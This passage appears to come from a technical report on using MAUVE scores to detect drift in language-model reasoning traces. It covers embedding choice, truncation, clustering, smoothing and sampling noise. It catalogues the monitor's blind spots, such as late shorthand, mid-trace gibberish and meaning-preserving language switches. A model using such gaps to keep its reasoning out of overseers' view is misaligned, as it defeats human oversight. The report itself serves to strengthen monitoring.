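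The 2021 paper reported a rank correlation of 0.952 between MAUVE and the human-likeness ranking of the eight model settings, where 1 would mean the same order. With eight settings, this means two pairs of neighbors were swapped. MAUVE ranked GPT-2 Medium with nucleus sampling above GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling, and Small with nucleus sampling above Large with ancestral sampling. Raters preferred the larger model both times. MAUVE seems to have been more sensitive to the sampling method than the raters were, although two cases are too few to show a pattern.

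The longer follow-up paper gives a lower figure, 0.857, because Pillutla and colleagues moved each setting's score up or down by one standard deviation, the typical variation between repeated runs, in whichever combination gave the worst agreement. Two more pairs can then swap order: XL with ancestral sampling falls below Small with nucleus sampling, and Large rises slightly above XL when both use nucleus sampling.

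The frontier integral scored higher on this test, at 0.929, because it clearly separated the first of those pairs in the order that raters preferred. With only eight settings, that one pair accounts for the gap between 0.857 and 0.929. This is a reason to report the frontier integral alongside MAUVE, but it doesn't establish that the frontier integral is the better measure.

MAUVE's lead over a much simpler method was also modest. Generation perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, and comparing the perplexity of model and human text gave a worst-case correlation of 0.810. However, perplexity is easier to fool. The researchers generated gibberish to match the perplexity of human writing, and MAUVE scored it below 0.06. For judgments of how sensible the text was, which are closer to what matters to someone reading traces, MAUVE's worst-case correlation was 0.762, against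 0.738 for perplexity.

A further check replaced human raters with classifiers trained to tell model text from human text. Lower classifier accuracy indicates more human-like text. MAUVE's ranking correlated with this measure at 0.956 for news articles and 0.905 for stories. This extends the evidence beyond web text, but a classifier can rely on features that no reader would notice.

### Conditions that change with reasoning traces

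These results show that MAUVE can rank short GPT-2 continuations roughly as people would. Several features of the experiments made this easier than detecting drift in reasoning traces.

Each model text had a human counterpart that began with the same words, so the two collections covered the same topics in the same proportions. People rarely write down their unedited thinking about competition problems, so a reference corpus for reasoning traces will usually differ from the traces in subject or purpose. That difference will cause part of the measured gap.

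Length is another obstacle, because raters judged at most 256 tokens and the scores used at most 1,024. A 1,024-token cut-off would discard about 97 percent of a response of the maximum length allowed in the earlier part of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Shorthand that appears only late in a trace, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, would probably fall after the cut-off.

The differences that MAUVE detected most clearly were very large. With greedy decoding, 86 percent of GPT-2 XL's texts ended in repetition, whereas a reasoning model may loop in only a few of its traces. Smaller differences were hard to distinguish from noise. With nucleus sampling, GPT-2 Large scored 0.936 and XL, about twice its size, scored 0.940, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.006, respectively. Two neighboring checkpoints from one training run may well differ less than those two models do.

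Finally, nobody asked the raters whether they could follow an argument, and none of the eight settings involved a model working on a problem.

In their software documentation, Pillutla and colleagues advise users to compare scores with one another and not to read much into a single value. The same nucleus-sampled XL text that scored 0.940 scores 0.955 with a smoothed version of the histograms, and a demonstration with 100 product reviews on each side gives 0.9917. Comparisons are valid only if every setting stays the same, including c, the number of texts and the number of clusters. They suggest raising c if all the scores are close to 1 and lowering it if they are all below about 0.4. Raising c spreads the scores out but increases the variation between runs, so it doesn't necessarily make a small difference easier to detect. For subtle differences, they recommend using more texts or more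 repeated runs, and they advise reporting the standard deviation with every score.

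## What the embedding model keeps and discards

MAUVE compares vectors, so a change in the writing affects the score only if it changes those vectors. Whether it does depends on the embedding model and on how the software condenses a whole text into a single vector.

### How a text becomes one vector

A language model computes a vector for each token, so users need a way to get one vector for the whole text. In GPT-2, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. MAUVE uses the last token's vector because no earlier one can reflect the whole text. RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in hidden words, uses the text on both sides of each token. With models of this kind, users often take the vector of a special token at the start. The other common method, mean pooling, averages the vectors of all the tokens.

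Two different texts almost never get identical vectors, so the embedding model erases hardly any differences completely, but it can make some too small to affect the score. Suppose that removing every "the" from a text moves its vector by 1 unit, while changing the subject moves it by 20. Clusters of such vectors will mostly follow the subject, so a text that loses every "the" will usually stay in the same cluster and leave the score unchanged.

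### Damaging human text on purpose

Altering human text in a known way and checking whether the score changes can show what an embedding registers. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) did this in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, using 5,000 human-written web articles of at most 512 tokens. Half served as the reference corpus. The researchers altered the other half in one way at a time and measured its distance from the reference. For comparison, they measured the distance for that half before alteration and for 2,500 texts by GPT-2 XL. They took each text's vector from its last word and used k-means to group the vectors into 500 clusters.

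Removing every "a", "an" and "the" from human text barely changed the divergence. The text without articles was still closer to the reference than GPT-2 XL's text on all five cluster-based divergences. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect, although it damages the grammar much less. Randomly swapping the first halves of the texts, so that a text might begin on one subject and end on another, also raised the divergence. The largest effects came from shuffling all the words and from removing all stopwords (common words such as "that" and "so"), either of which made the texts look completely unlike the reference.

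The effect of shuffling shows that the vectors reflect more than which words a text contains. The result for articles is less encouraging, because people taking quick notes, a style that DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to imitate, tend to drop small words first. If a model's traces lost words in the same order as they drifted toward this style, the score might stay flat at first and fall sharply only once most of the function words were gone.

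Pimentel and colleagues also tested whether a text's cluster predicts its share of stopwords or punctuation. Even with large embedding models and many clusters, the cluster explained only about 20 percent of the variation. So although removing every stopword changes the score, ordinary differences between wordy and terse writers affect it only weakly. A model that gradually became terser would at first stay within this ordinary range.

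Some information reaches the vectors but has little effect on the clusters. The researchers could predict a news article's author from its cluster when they formed the clusters on articles from the same collection, but not when they formed them on general web text. The same was true of the topic of newsgroup posts. MAUVE forms its clusters on the human and model texts it compares, so a difference in style will shape them only if it is large relative to the other differences among those texts. Early drift probably won't be that large. Pimentel and colleagues also compressed the vectors before clustering, keeping 90 percent of their variation, and a small but consistent change could lie mostly in the discarded 10 percent.

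### Ten wrong tokens

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the position of an error affects MAUVE. The experiment used 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, half of them as the reference. In each of the others, ten consecutive tokens, about 4 percent of the text, were either shuffled or replaced with random tokens. MAUVE was then computed with three embedding models, including ELECTRA, which had been trained to detect words that another model had swapped into a text.

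| Error in every paragraph | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

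With GPT-2 embeddings, random tokens at the start of the text lowered the MAUVE score by 1.3 percent, which is less than its standard deviation between runs. Random tokens at the end lowered it by 99.4 percent, almost to its minimum. With RoBERTa embeddings, random tokens lowered the score by about 90 percent or more in every position. Shuffled tokens lowered it less, by 38 to 75 percent.

He and colleagues trace the difference to attention, which determines how much each token's vector draws on other tokens. In the samples they examined, GPT-2 mostly attended to the tokens just before the current one, while RoBERTa attended heavily to particular tokens wherever they were in the text. GPT-2's last vector seems to depend mainly on the final words, although it could reflect everything before it.

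This is a serious weakness for trace monitoring because the end of a trace may be its least revealing part. Many traces finish with a stock phrase that announces the answer. Training that changed only that phrase could sharply lower the score, yet the score might hardly move if the reasoning in the middle degenerated. The default settings cut traces off at 1,024 tokens, so the vector for a longer trace mainly reflects whatever the model was writing at that point.

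The results may also help explain why missing articles had so little effect. GPT-2 XL's last vector probably depends on the final words too, and there may be only one or two articles among them. Removing all stopwords would change the ending much more.

When He and colleagues switched pairs of sentences within a paragraph, leaving the last sentence in place, neither the GPT-2 score nor the RoBERTa score fell consistently as they switched more pairs. This matters for reasoning traces, where much of the argument depends on sentence order. The ELECTRA score passed this test and all their other tests. MAUVE with ELECTRA also agreed best with the human ratings of GPT-2 text that Pillutla and colleagues had collected. Its rank correlation was 0.976 for both how human-like and how sensible the text was, compared with 0.952 and 0.881 for GPT-2 embeddings.

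ELECTRA is therefore the strongest of the three on this evidence, but it penalized missing articles and prepositions much more heavily than the other measures did. Errors in 4 percent of the tokens brought its score close to the floor, which leaves little room to distinguish a small problem from a large one. Unlike Wikipedia paragraphs, traces contain equations, bullet points and half-finished lines, and these harmless differences might put their scores near the floor from the start.

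### Why agreement on rankings is weak evidence

The MAUVE researchers' results seem to suggest that the choice of embedding hardly matters. Pillutla and colleagues scored GPT-2's web texts with several embeddings and compared the resulting rankings of model sizes and decoding methods. The rankings from GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings had a correlation of 0.962. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. Averaging those vectors over each text produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.993 with the one from GPT-2 embeddings. GloVe also agreed slightly better with human ratings.

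Methods that compare strings directly did much worse. One counted the three-token sequences that two texts share, and another counted shared five-token subsequences, allowing gaps. Their rankings correlated at 0.727 and 0.783 with the GPT-2 ranking, and at most 0.5 with any of the human ratings. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers limited computing time by using 800 and 200 texts for these methods instead of 5,000. However, they also gave these methods an advantage by picking the settings that agreed best with the human ratings.

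MAUVE scores computed with GloVe and GPT-2 embeddings rank GPT-2 settings almost identically, but they differ in their sensitivity to word order. The GloVe version averages the word vectors in each text, so shuffling the words doesn't change the score. With GPT-2 embeddings, the same shuffling lowers it. RoBERTa and GPT-2 embeddings also give similar rankings, yet ten random tokens at the start of a paragraph lowered one score by 96 percent and the other by 1 percent.

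This can happen because the models in the ranking differ in many ways at once. If each of four generators is better than the last at both choosing words and ordering them, an embedding that registers only word choice and one that registers only word order will rank the four identically, with a correlation of 1. If training then damages the best generator's word order but not its vocabulary, only the word-order score will change. GPT-2's settings resemble the four generators, since a larger model or a better decoding method tends to reduce repetition and improve coherence and vocabulary together, while drift may affect only one of these.

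Even within the GPT-2 tests, the choice of embedding changed the results of some closer comparisons. With RoBERTa embeddings, the four model sizes didn't rank in the expected order under ancestral sampling, and a different nucleus-sampling threshold scored best for GPT-2 Large. Comparisons between neighboring checkpoints are likely to be close too.

Pillutla and colleagues also checked whether a model scores better when it supplies the embeddings. They compared news articles by GPT-2 and by Grover, a model built to write news, using embeddings from each model. Both sets of embeddings placed Grover's articles closer to real news, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.971. An overseer could therefore consider taking embeddings from the model under study, but should use a single frozen copy for the whole series. If each checkpoint embedded its own traces, the vectors of the human texts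 would also change between checkpoints.

### Clusters or embeddings

Researchers disagree about which part of MAUVE makes it work. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it was "right for the wrong reasons". In theory, MAUVE estimates a divergence between two distributions over whole texts, but in practice it compares two histograms of clusters. To test how well the histograms approximate the text distributions, they used GPT-2, which assigns an exact probability to any text. The probabilities estimated from clusters correlated negatively with GPT-2's, while a simple statistical model of five-word sequences did far better.

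Yet scores computed from clusters agreed better with human ratings than scores computed from word sequences for all five divergences that Pimentel and colleagues tested, including MAUVE's area under the curve. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and KL(Q‖P) agreed slightly better with the ratings than MAUVE's formula did. The researchers concluded that MAUVE succeeds because of the clusters, not its new divergence.

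Pillutla and colleagues argue that MAUVE does not depend on clustering. They kept the embeddings and replaced the clustering with either a method based on each vector's nearest neighbors or a classifier trained to separate human vectors from model vectors. Both worked nearly as well with suitable settings. When they kept MAUVE's formula but computed it from the models' own probabilities instead of embeddings, its worst-case correlation with the human-likeness ratings dropped to 0.371. They conclude that good embeddings are key.

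Their reply is convincing on this point because the original comparison set clusters of embeddings against sequences of words, which changed two things at once and couldn't show which one mattered. Both groups still find that the exact divergence matters little and that comparing raw strings works badly. The choice of embedding model therefore deserves more attention in a drift monitor than the choice of divergence.

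Pimentel and colleagues suggest that MAUVE may match human rankings because good text generators already write grammatically, so a measure that ignores surface features can better capture differences in coherence. That helps when ranking generators, but most of the reported changes in reasoning text are in wording and form, and the same insensitivity could hide them. String methods failed at ranking GPT-2 models but can still be useful for monitoring, since a count of three-token sequences would immediately detect "Dg" in place of "Dog".

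### Traces longer than the input limit

Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and the software usually drops any text beyond it without a warning (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). A limit of 512 tokens covers only the first few hundred words. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) found in *ACTG-ARL* that earlier work on synthetic text had computed MAUVE scores using embedding models with default limits between 75 and 256 tokens, so the published scores described only the opening of longer texts.

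The problem is much worse for reasoning traces. In a trace of 32,768 tokens, 75 tokens are about 0.2 percent of the text and 512 tokens are about 1.6 percent. Switching to RoBERTa gives a vector that reflects the whole input, but it also halves the maximum input length, because RoBERTa's limit is 512 tokens, half of GPT-2's. If traces grow longer during training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, a fixed limit means the score reflects a shrinking share of each trace.

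Hu and colleagues also scored one synthetic dataset with several embedding models. MAUVE scores were higher with the weaker models than with the more capable Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which suggests that the weaker models' embeddings left out real differences from the human text. Truncation might explain part of the gap, since one of the weaker models has the 75-token limit. A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, because a capable model's embeddings may also reflect differences that don't matter to the user. Still, a high score from a small embedding model is poor evidence that traces are human-like.

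An embedding model with a longer input limit can take in more of a text, but it may not represent every part equally. *Jina Embeddings 2* (2023) introduced a model that accepts 8,192 tokens, and *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes embedding models trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the vector of a full text with separate vectors for its beginning, middle and end. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the cosine similarity to the full text, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. For most of the other models, the beginning was also the part most similar to the full text.

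Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, ruled out the possibility that beginnings are simply more informative. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order, and tested two multilingual models that accept 8,192 tokens, one that uses a start token and one that uses mean pooling. In both models, whichever article came first had the strongest influence on the document's vector. In the start-token model, the earliest tokens received the most attention, and spreading attention evenly over the document gave later articles more weight.

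Embedding models that give most weight to the start of a text have the opposite bias from GPT-2's last token. They would emphasize the opening of a trace, where the reasoning model may only be restating the problem, over the later stretches where DeepSeek-V3.2 starts writing in shorthand.

#### Averaging and splitting

Averaging has a different weakness. If ten tokens of a 256-token paragraph change, they make up about 4 percent of the average. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, they make up 0.1 percent. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a related result about texts with varied content. Let D be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the k sentences of a text. If the text's vector is the average of the sentence vectors, its average distance from them is

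1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

For ten similar sentences with D = 0.1, this is about 0.05. For ten varied sentences with D = 0.4, it is 0.2, so the text's vector resembles any one of them less closely. The formula assumes plain averaging, but Gao and colleagues found the same tendency when a real embedding model processed ten sentences as one text, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two distances. They also prove that this kind of averaging brings the vectors of different texts closer together. A trace that tries several approaches, checks them and starts again has varied content, so averaging would blur it more than it would a polished solution.

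Averaging can help, though, when a change affects every sentence. The average then shifts as much as a typical sentence does, while random differences between sentences partly cancel out. Mean pooling may therefore work better for detecting a general increase in jargon than a short burst of gibberish.

The main alternative is to split each trace into chunks and embed them separately. A 32,768-token trace makes 64 chunks of 512 tokens, and gibberish in one chunk is no longer averaged with the rest of the trace. An overseer would have to split the human texts in the same way, because length alone affects the score. The chunks also shouldn't be too short. Pillutla and colleagues advise using texts of at least 256 tokens, and preferably 512, because MAUVE doesn't always detect differences between shorter ones.

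Chunks split from the same trace are not independent, just as repeated attempts at one problem are not. Long traces also supply more chunks than short ones, and harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so the hard problems would dominate the comparison. Drawing the same number of chunks from each trace avoids this. Comparing openings with openings and late chunks with late chunks also makes sense, because it would show whether the wording changes as a trace goes on. Separate chunks can't show whether the argument holds together from one chunk to the next. Splitting still looks like the best of these options for traces of many thousands of tokens, because only splitting gives the late parts their full weight without needing a new embedding model.

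#### Mixed languages and notation

Schuhmacher and colleagues also built documents whose first article was in one language and the rest in another. English articles kept a strong influence on the vector even in late positions, while German articles in the same positions lost much of theirs. With the start-token model, Chinese articles also kept much of their influence. If the same holds for reasoning traces, the vector of an English trace that switches to Hindi halfway would still mostly reflect the English part.

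Multilingual embedding models may also miss language switching, the best-documented change in reasoning text. Developers usually train these models to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so that a search in one language finds documents in another. A switch from English to Chinese that preserves the meaning may therefore barely change the vector. The experiments also used whole articles of at least 1,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about a single Russian word in an English sentence.

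Mathematics and code add another uncertainty, because Pimentel and colleagues, He and colleagues and Schuhmacher and colleagues all tested ordinary prose. In traces full of equations, the amount of notation could become one of the largest differences between vectors. Using the same problems for every checkpoint removes the differences caused by the prompts, but one checkpoint may still use more notation than another on the same problems, which could be drift or just good mathematics.

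### What each embedding would probably miss

The table applies these results to changes that researchers have reported in reasoning text. Its entries are inferences, because the tests used much shorter and more ordinary texts.

| Embedding | Drift it would probably miss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last token | Gibberish, loops or foreign words in the middle of a trace; the first signs of note-taking style | The vector depends mainly on the final words before the cut-off |
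| RoBERTa | Steps in the wrong order; anything after 512 tokens | Insensitive to sentence order; short input limit |
| ELECTRA | Anything after 512 tokens; further change once the score is near its floor | Short input limit; very strong reaction to small errors |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | Broken syntax; ordinary words with new meanings | Word order has no effect, and each word has one fixed vector |
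| Small sentence-embedding models | Nearly everything in a long trace | Default limits of 75 to 256 tokens |
| Long-context multilingual models | Shorthand late in a trace; switches of language that keep the meaning | Bias toward the opening; similar vectors for translations |

Splitting traces into chunks would remove most of the entries caused by input limits and reduce those caused by position, but it would help less with the rest. A 512-token chunk would contain only about three of GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words, which make up 0.55 percent of tokens. The new meanings that o3 gave to "watchers" and "scoreboard" would be even harder to detect. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA can give a word a different vector in a new context, but to be detected, a handful of such words would have to change the vector of the whole chunk.

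An overseer can test an embedding before relying on it, as He and colleagues tested theirs. The overseer could take traces from an early checkpoint, remove the articles from some, and replace one word in 180 with its Russian translation in others. If an edit changes the score no more than it varies between two unaltered batches, the embedding is unlikely to reveal the same change during training.

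## How clustering and sample size move the score

A MAUVE score depends on the number of clusters and the number of texts as well as on the writing. Using too few clusters hides real differences, while having too few texts per cluster makes two samples of the same writing look different. The released software bases the number of clusters on the number of texts, so changing the sample size usually changes the clustering too.

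### Differences inside a cluster

K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance between the vectors and their nearest centers. Each cluster is the region of embedding space closest to one center, with boundaries halfway between neighboring centers. The procedure does not use information about which texts are human, so its boundaries need not fall where human and model writing differ. They are more likely to follow the subject of the problems.

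Pimentel and colleagues show exactly what this leaves out. The probability of a text x is the probability of its cluster c multiplied by the probability of the text given that cluster. The KL divergence between whole texts therefore splits into two parts, a result known as the chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)] + Σ P(c) · KL(P(x|c) ‖ Q(x|c))

The KL divergence between human and model texts is the divergence between their cluster histograms plus the average divergence between human and model texts within the same cluster. MAUVE drops the second term, which is never negative, so the true histograms can understate the difference between the texts but not overstate it. The same holds for every mixture on MAUVE's curve.

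Suppose there are two clusters, one for geometry and one for algebra, and both people and the model split their work evenly between them. In each cluster, 10 percent of the human texts are in shorthand, compared with 60 percent of the traces. The histograms are identical, so the first sum is zero and MAUVE is 1. The second sum is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.551

If the clusters instead separated shorthand from full sentences, all of the 0.551 would be in the first sum and the MAUVE score would reflect it, even though the texts and their vectors would be the same.

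A slight change in every trace can also go unnoticed. If training moves all the vectors a little in one direction, traces near the middle of a cluster stay in it. Traces near a boundary may move into another cluster, but a cluster that loses traces on one side can gain others on the opposite side, so its count may hardly change.

### Few clusters or many

Using more clusters exposes more of these hidden differences, but leaves fewer texts for estimating each cluster's share. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, introduced the frontier integral and worked out how its error depends on sample size. In their later paper, Pillutla and colleagues combine the two sources of error in one bound:

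average error ≤ C · [(√(k/n) + k/n) · ln n + 1/k]

Here k is the number of clusters, n is the number of texts on each side, and C is a constant that the researchers leave unspecified. The √(k/n) term covers random error in the cluster shares. The k/n term covers missing mass, the probability that belongs to clusters from which the sample happens to contain no text. The 1/k term covers the differences that clustering hides. For 5,000 texts on each side, the terms are:

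| Clusters k | √(k/n) | k/n | 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

Ignoring the logarithm, the sampling and clustering errors balance when the number of clusters, k, is near the cube root of the sample size, n. That is about 17 clusters here, but the software uses 500.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the 1/k term assumes ideal clusters, which would group texts by the ratio P(x)/Q(x). Texts twice as probable from a person as from the model would go together wherever they lay in the embedding space. Nobody knows that ratio for real text. Pimentel and colleagues point out that no formula exists for finding the ideal clusters and that the error with ordinary ones may be large. Seventeen k-means clusters of mathematical traces might do little more than separate geometry from algebra.

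The bound is also very loose. With C = 1, it comes to about 3.5 for 500 clusters, although the frontier integral can't exceed 1. The bound covers the worst case, and the error can be much smaller when a few clusters hold most of the texts. Pillutla and colleagues use this to justify large numbers of clusters on real data.

They also measured the sampling error directly. They sorted 5,000 human web texts and 5,000 texts by GPT-2 Large into 64 clusters, then drew smaller samples from the resulting histograms 100 times. As the samples grew, the error fell faster than the bound predicts. The bound therefore helps explain the trade-off, but an overseer can't use it to decide how many traces to collect.

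### Empty clusters and smoothing

A cluster may contain no human text because people don't write that way, or because the sample missed the people who do. If the two sources are identical and contribute equally many texts, a cluster of four texts will come entirely from one source about one time in eight. For a cluster of 20, the chance is about two in a million. But 16 attempts at a single question could make up most of such a cluster, so an overseer should check how many different questions it contains before treating it as a new style of writing.

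Smoothing corrects for missing mass by pretending that every cluster holds a little more text than it does. Pillutla and colleagues use the Krichevsky-Trofimov method, which adds half a text to every count:

smoothed share = (count + 1/2) / (n + k/2)

With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, an empty cluster gets a share of 0.5/5,250, or about 0.0001. Smoothing in effect replaces 4.8 percent of each histogram with a flat one. This moves both histograms toward the same flat shape, which brings them closer together and raises MAUVE.

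In simulations with artificial distributions, smoothing reduced the error of the frontier integral, especially when there were nearly as many clusters as texts. No smoothing method was best in every case, so the researchers chose Krichevsky-Trofimov smoothing as a rule of thumb because it did well with many clusters and remained competitive with few.

The effect on real scores can be considerable. These are some of the GPT-2 results, with empty entries counted across both histograms, which have 1,000 entries in all:

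| Model and decoding | MAUVE without smoothing | MAUVE with smoothing | Empty entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, greedy | 0.008 | 0.019 | 373 |
| Medium, ancestral | 0.373 | 0.446 | 77 |
| Large, ancestral | 0.845 | 0.878 | 30 |
| XL, ancestral | 0.882 | 0.908 | 28 |
| Large, nucleus | 0.936 | 0.952 | 27 |
| XL, nucleus | 0.940 | 0.955 | 23 |

Smoothing raised the score of XL with ancestral sampling by 0.026. That is more than six times the unsmoothed gap between Large and XL with nucleus sampling, but less than the 0.037 gap between them with ancestral sampling. Smoothing did not change the ranking of any of the settings.

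An overseer can use either the smoothed or the unsmoothed score, as long as it is the same one throughout a series. The scores in the original 2021 paper are unsmoothed, those in the later paper are smoothed by default, and the software returns both. Switching halfway through a training run could produce a jump in the score that looks like the traces suddenly becoming more human.

### Two samples from one source

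Even a model that wrote exactly like people would not score 1, because two samples from the same source never fill the clusters in identical proportions. A null comparison, which scores two such samples against each other, shows how much of a measured distance is due to this sampling variation.

The size of the effect is fairly easy to estimate for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a cluster has a true share p, and each side contributes n independent texts. The two observed shares will differ by chance, and the expected square of their difference is 2p(1 − p)/n. When two histograms are close, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly one eighth of the sum of these squares, each divided by p. The expected value is therefore

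(1/8) Σ [2p(1 − p)/n] / p = (k − 1)/(4n)

The shares cancel out, so the expected divergence depends only on the number of clusters and the number of texts. With 500 clusters, it is 0.025 for 5,000 texts on each side and 0.125 for 1,000 texts on each side. In the earlier backtracking example, the model backtracked in 90 percent of its traces and people did so in half of theirs, yet the divergence was only 0.102. Two samples of the same writing can therefore appear further apart than that model was from people, just because each cluster holds so few texts.

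The formula is rough when clusters are small. With 1,000 texts and 500 clusters, each side averages two texts per cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a more exact calculation gives about 0.15 instead of 0.125. With 5,000 texts, it gives 0.026, which is close to the formula's result. Smoothing removes little of this noise, about a tenth with 5,000 texts and 500 clusters.

For the frontier integral, the corresponding formula is (k − 1)/(3n), or 0.033 at the default settings, and MAUVE is about 0.965. This fits the experiment with ten wrong tokens, where unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs scored between 0.961 and 0.969 against other human paragraphs. Each side had 1,000 paragraphs, which the software would sort into 100 clusters by default, so the ratio of clusters to texts would be the same. In the test where GPT-2 XL scored 0.940, a perfect model would have scored about 0.965, or perhaps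 slightly more because its texts would have begun with the same words as the human ones.

Pimentel and colleagues' unaltered human text served as a null comparison. With 2,500 texts per side and 500 clusters, the formula gives a divergence of 0.05, or roughly 0.035 after their smoothing. They found that removing articles made almost no difference relative to this nonzero baseline.

A measured null comparison is safer than the formula, but it must use the same number of texts and clusters as the real comparison. Splitting 5,000 human texts in half and keeping 500 clusters would double the expected noise. The null comparison can also be made without extra text by pooling the human texts and the traces, shuffling their labels, and recomputing the divergence with the same clusters. Repeating this many times gives the average noise and its spread.

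Subtracting the average noise works reasonably well only for small distances. Two histograms with no cluster in common have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.693 at any sample size, so sampling noise adds nothing and subtracting 0.025 would make the estimate too low.

#### Unequal and dependent samples

If the two sides have different numbers of texts, n and m, the formula becomes

(k − 1)/8 · (1/n + 1/m)

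With 5,000 human texts, 1,000 traces and 500 clusters, this gives 0.075. The smaller collection causes most of the noise, so adding to the larger one helps little.

The formula also shows that sampling the same problem repeatedly can raise the expected divergence. Suppose 5,000 traces consist of four attempts at each of 1,250 problems. In the worst case, all four attempts always fall into the same cluster, and the batch carries only as much information as 1,250 independent traces. The expected divergence then rises from 0.025 to about 0.062. Shuffling individual labels would miss this increase because it treats the attempts as independent. Drawing one trace per problem would be better, as would estimating the noise from two batches that use different problems.

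### Why small samples look optimistic

Pillutla and colleagues warn in their software guide that MAUVE is "biased towards optimism" when samples are small, so the score typically falls as users add texts. The null comparison seems to imply that the score should rise instead, since small samples are noisier and noise makes two collections look further apart.

The default settings probably explain this. According to *Detailed API*, the software sets the number of clusters to a tenth of the number of texts unless the user chooses another value. The table shows the expected noise with and without this rule.

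| Texts per side | Clusters | How the clusters are set | Expected Jensen-Shannon divergence from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | Default | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 500 | Default | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | Default | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 500 | Fixed | 0.125 |
| 5,000 | 500 | Fixed | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 500 | Fixed | 0.006 |

Under the default rule, adding texts makes the clusters finer but leaves the average noise the same. Going from 1,000 texts to 5,000 raises the number of clusters from 100 to 500. The finer clusters usually expose more of the real difference between the collections, so the score falls. When the number of clusters is fixed, adding texts mainly removes noise, so the score rises.

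Pillutla and colleagues credit Djolonga and colleagues with finding that too few clusters make distributions look too close and too few samples make them look too far apart. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the number of clusters grows with the sample size. The software's guide suggests keeping 500 clusters when there are more than 5,000 texts per side, because k-means becomes slow beyond that. A user who follows this advice could see MAUVE fall as the sample grows to 5,000 texts per side, then rise as it grows further.

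The default rule is also consistent with the guide's other warning, that scores vary more between runs when samples are small. With a tenth as many clusters as texts, the average noise is about 0.025 whatever the sample size, but its standard deviation is roughly 0.0035 with 1,000 texts and 0.0016 with 5,000. At the larger size, the noise is therefore mostly a nearly constant offset that affects every checkpoint in much the same way. An overseer could mistake this offset for a real distance from human text, but would be less likely to mistake it for drift.

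The software's demonstration on product reviews is meant to run quickly. With 100 reviews per side, it uses only 10 clusters. It gives a score of 0.9917, but two samples of that size from the same source would average about 0.97, so the 0.9917 is little evidence of how closely GPT-2 XL's reviews match human ones.

The rule is one reason to use the same number of texts for every checkpoint. If an overseer scored early checkpoints with 1,000 traces and 1,000 human texts, and later ones with 5,000 of each, the default rule alone could make the model seem to drift.

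### Sample size and repeated runs

Pillutla and colleagues recommend using texts of at least 256 tokens and at least 1,000 texts per side, but in their software guide they recommend at least a few thousand texts. These numbers come from experience with GPT-2, mostly from ranking quite different models, so 1,000 traces may be too few for comparing neighboring checkpoints.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The score depends on chance in at least two ways, because the model samples its text at random and k-means starts from random centers. The software runs k-means from five starting points and keeps the best result, which reduces the variation from k-means. But it uses the same seed, 25, unless the user changes it, so running it twice on the same texts will normally give the same score, which isn't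 evidence of precision. A proper repeat needs newly sampled traces and a new seed for k-means.

Even then, the standard deviations published for the GPT-2 tests may not include the effect of choosing different human texts. Greedy decoding usually gave the same score on every run, which suggests that the researchers kept those texts fixed. Such an omission would matter more for claims about how far a model is from human writing in general than when an overseer compares checkpoints with one another, because the checkpoints all share the same reference.

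### Clusters that change between checkpoints

MAUVE forms new clusters for every comparison by running k-means on the human texts and the checkpoint's traces together. The clusters for checkpoint A therefore differ from those for checkpoint B, so even the histogram of the unchanged human texts will differ. A change in the score then reflects both the change in the traces and the change in the clusters. Using the same seed doesn't solve this, because k-means still runs on different vectors.

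This could make gradual drift look sudden in a plot of the score. Suppose a model gradually mixes more Chinese into its English traces. At first, the vectors vary mostly by problem subject, so the clusters follow subject and don't separate traces by how much Chinese they contain. Once mixing is common enough to be a major source of variation, k-means starts to form clusters around it. Differences that had built up over thousands of training steps would then enter the score within a few checkpoints.

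Alternatively, an overseer can fit the clusters once and use them for every checkpoint, much as Pillutla and colleagues did when they measured sampling error. Each cluster then means the same thing throughout the series, so the overseer can see which ones are gaining traces. But fixed clusters may fail to separate out a new kind of text, just as the clusters that Pimentel and colleagues formed on general web text didn't separate authors or topics in other collections.

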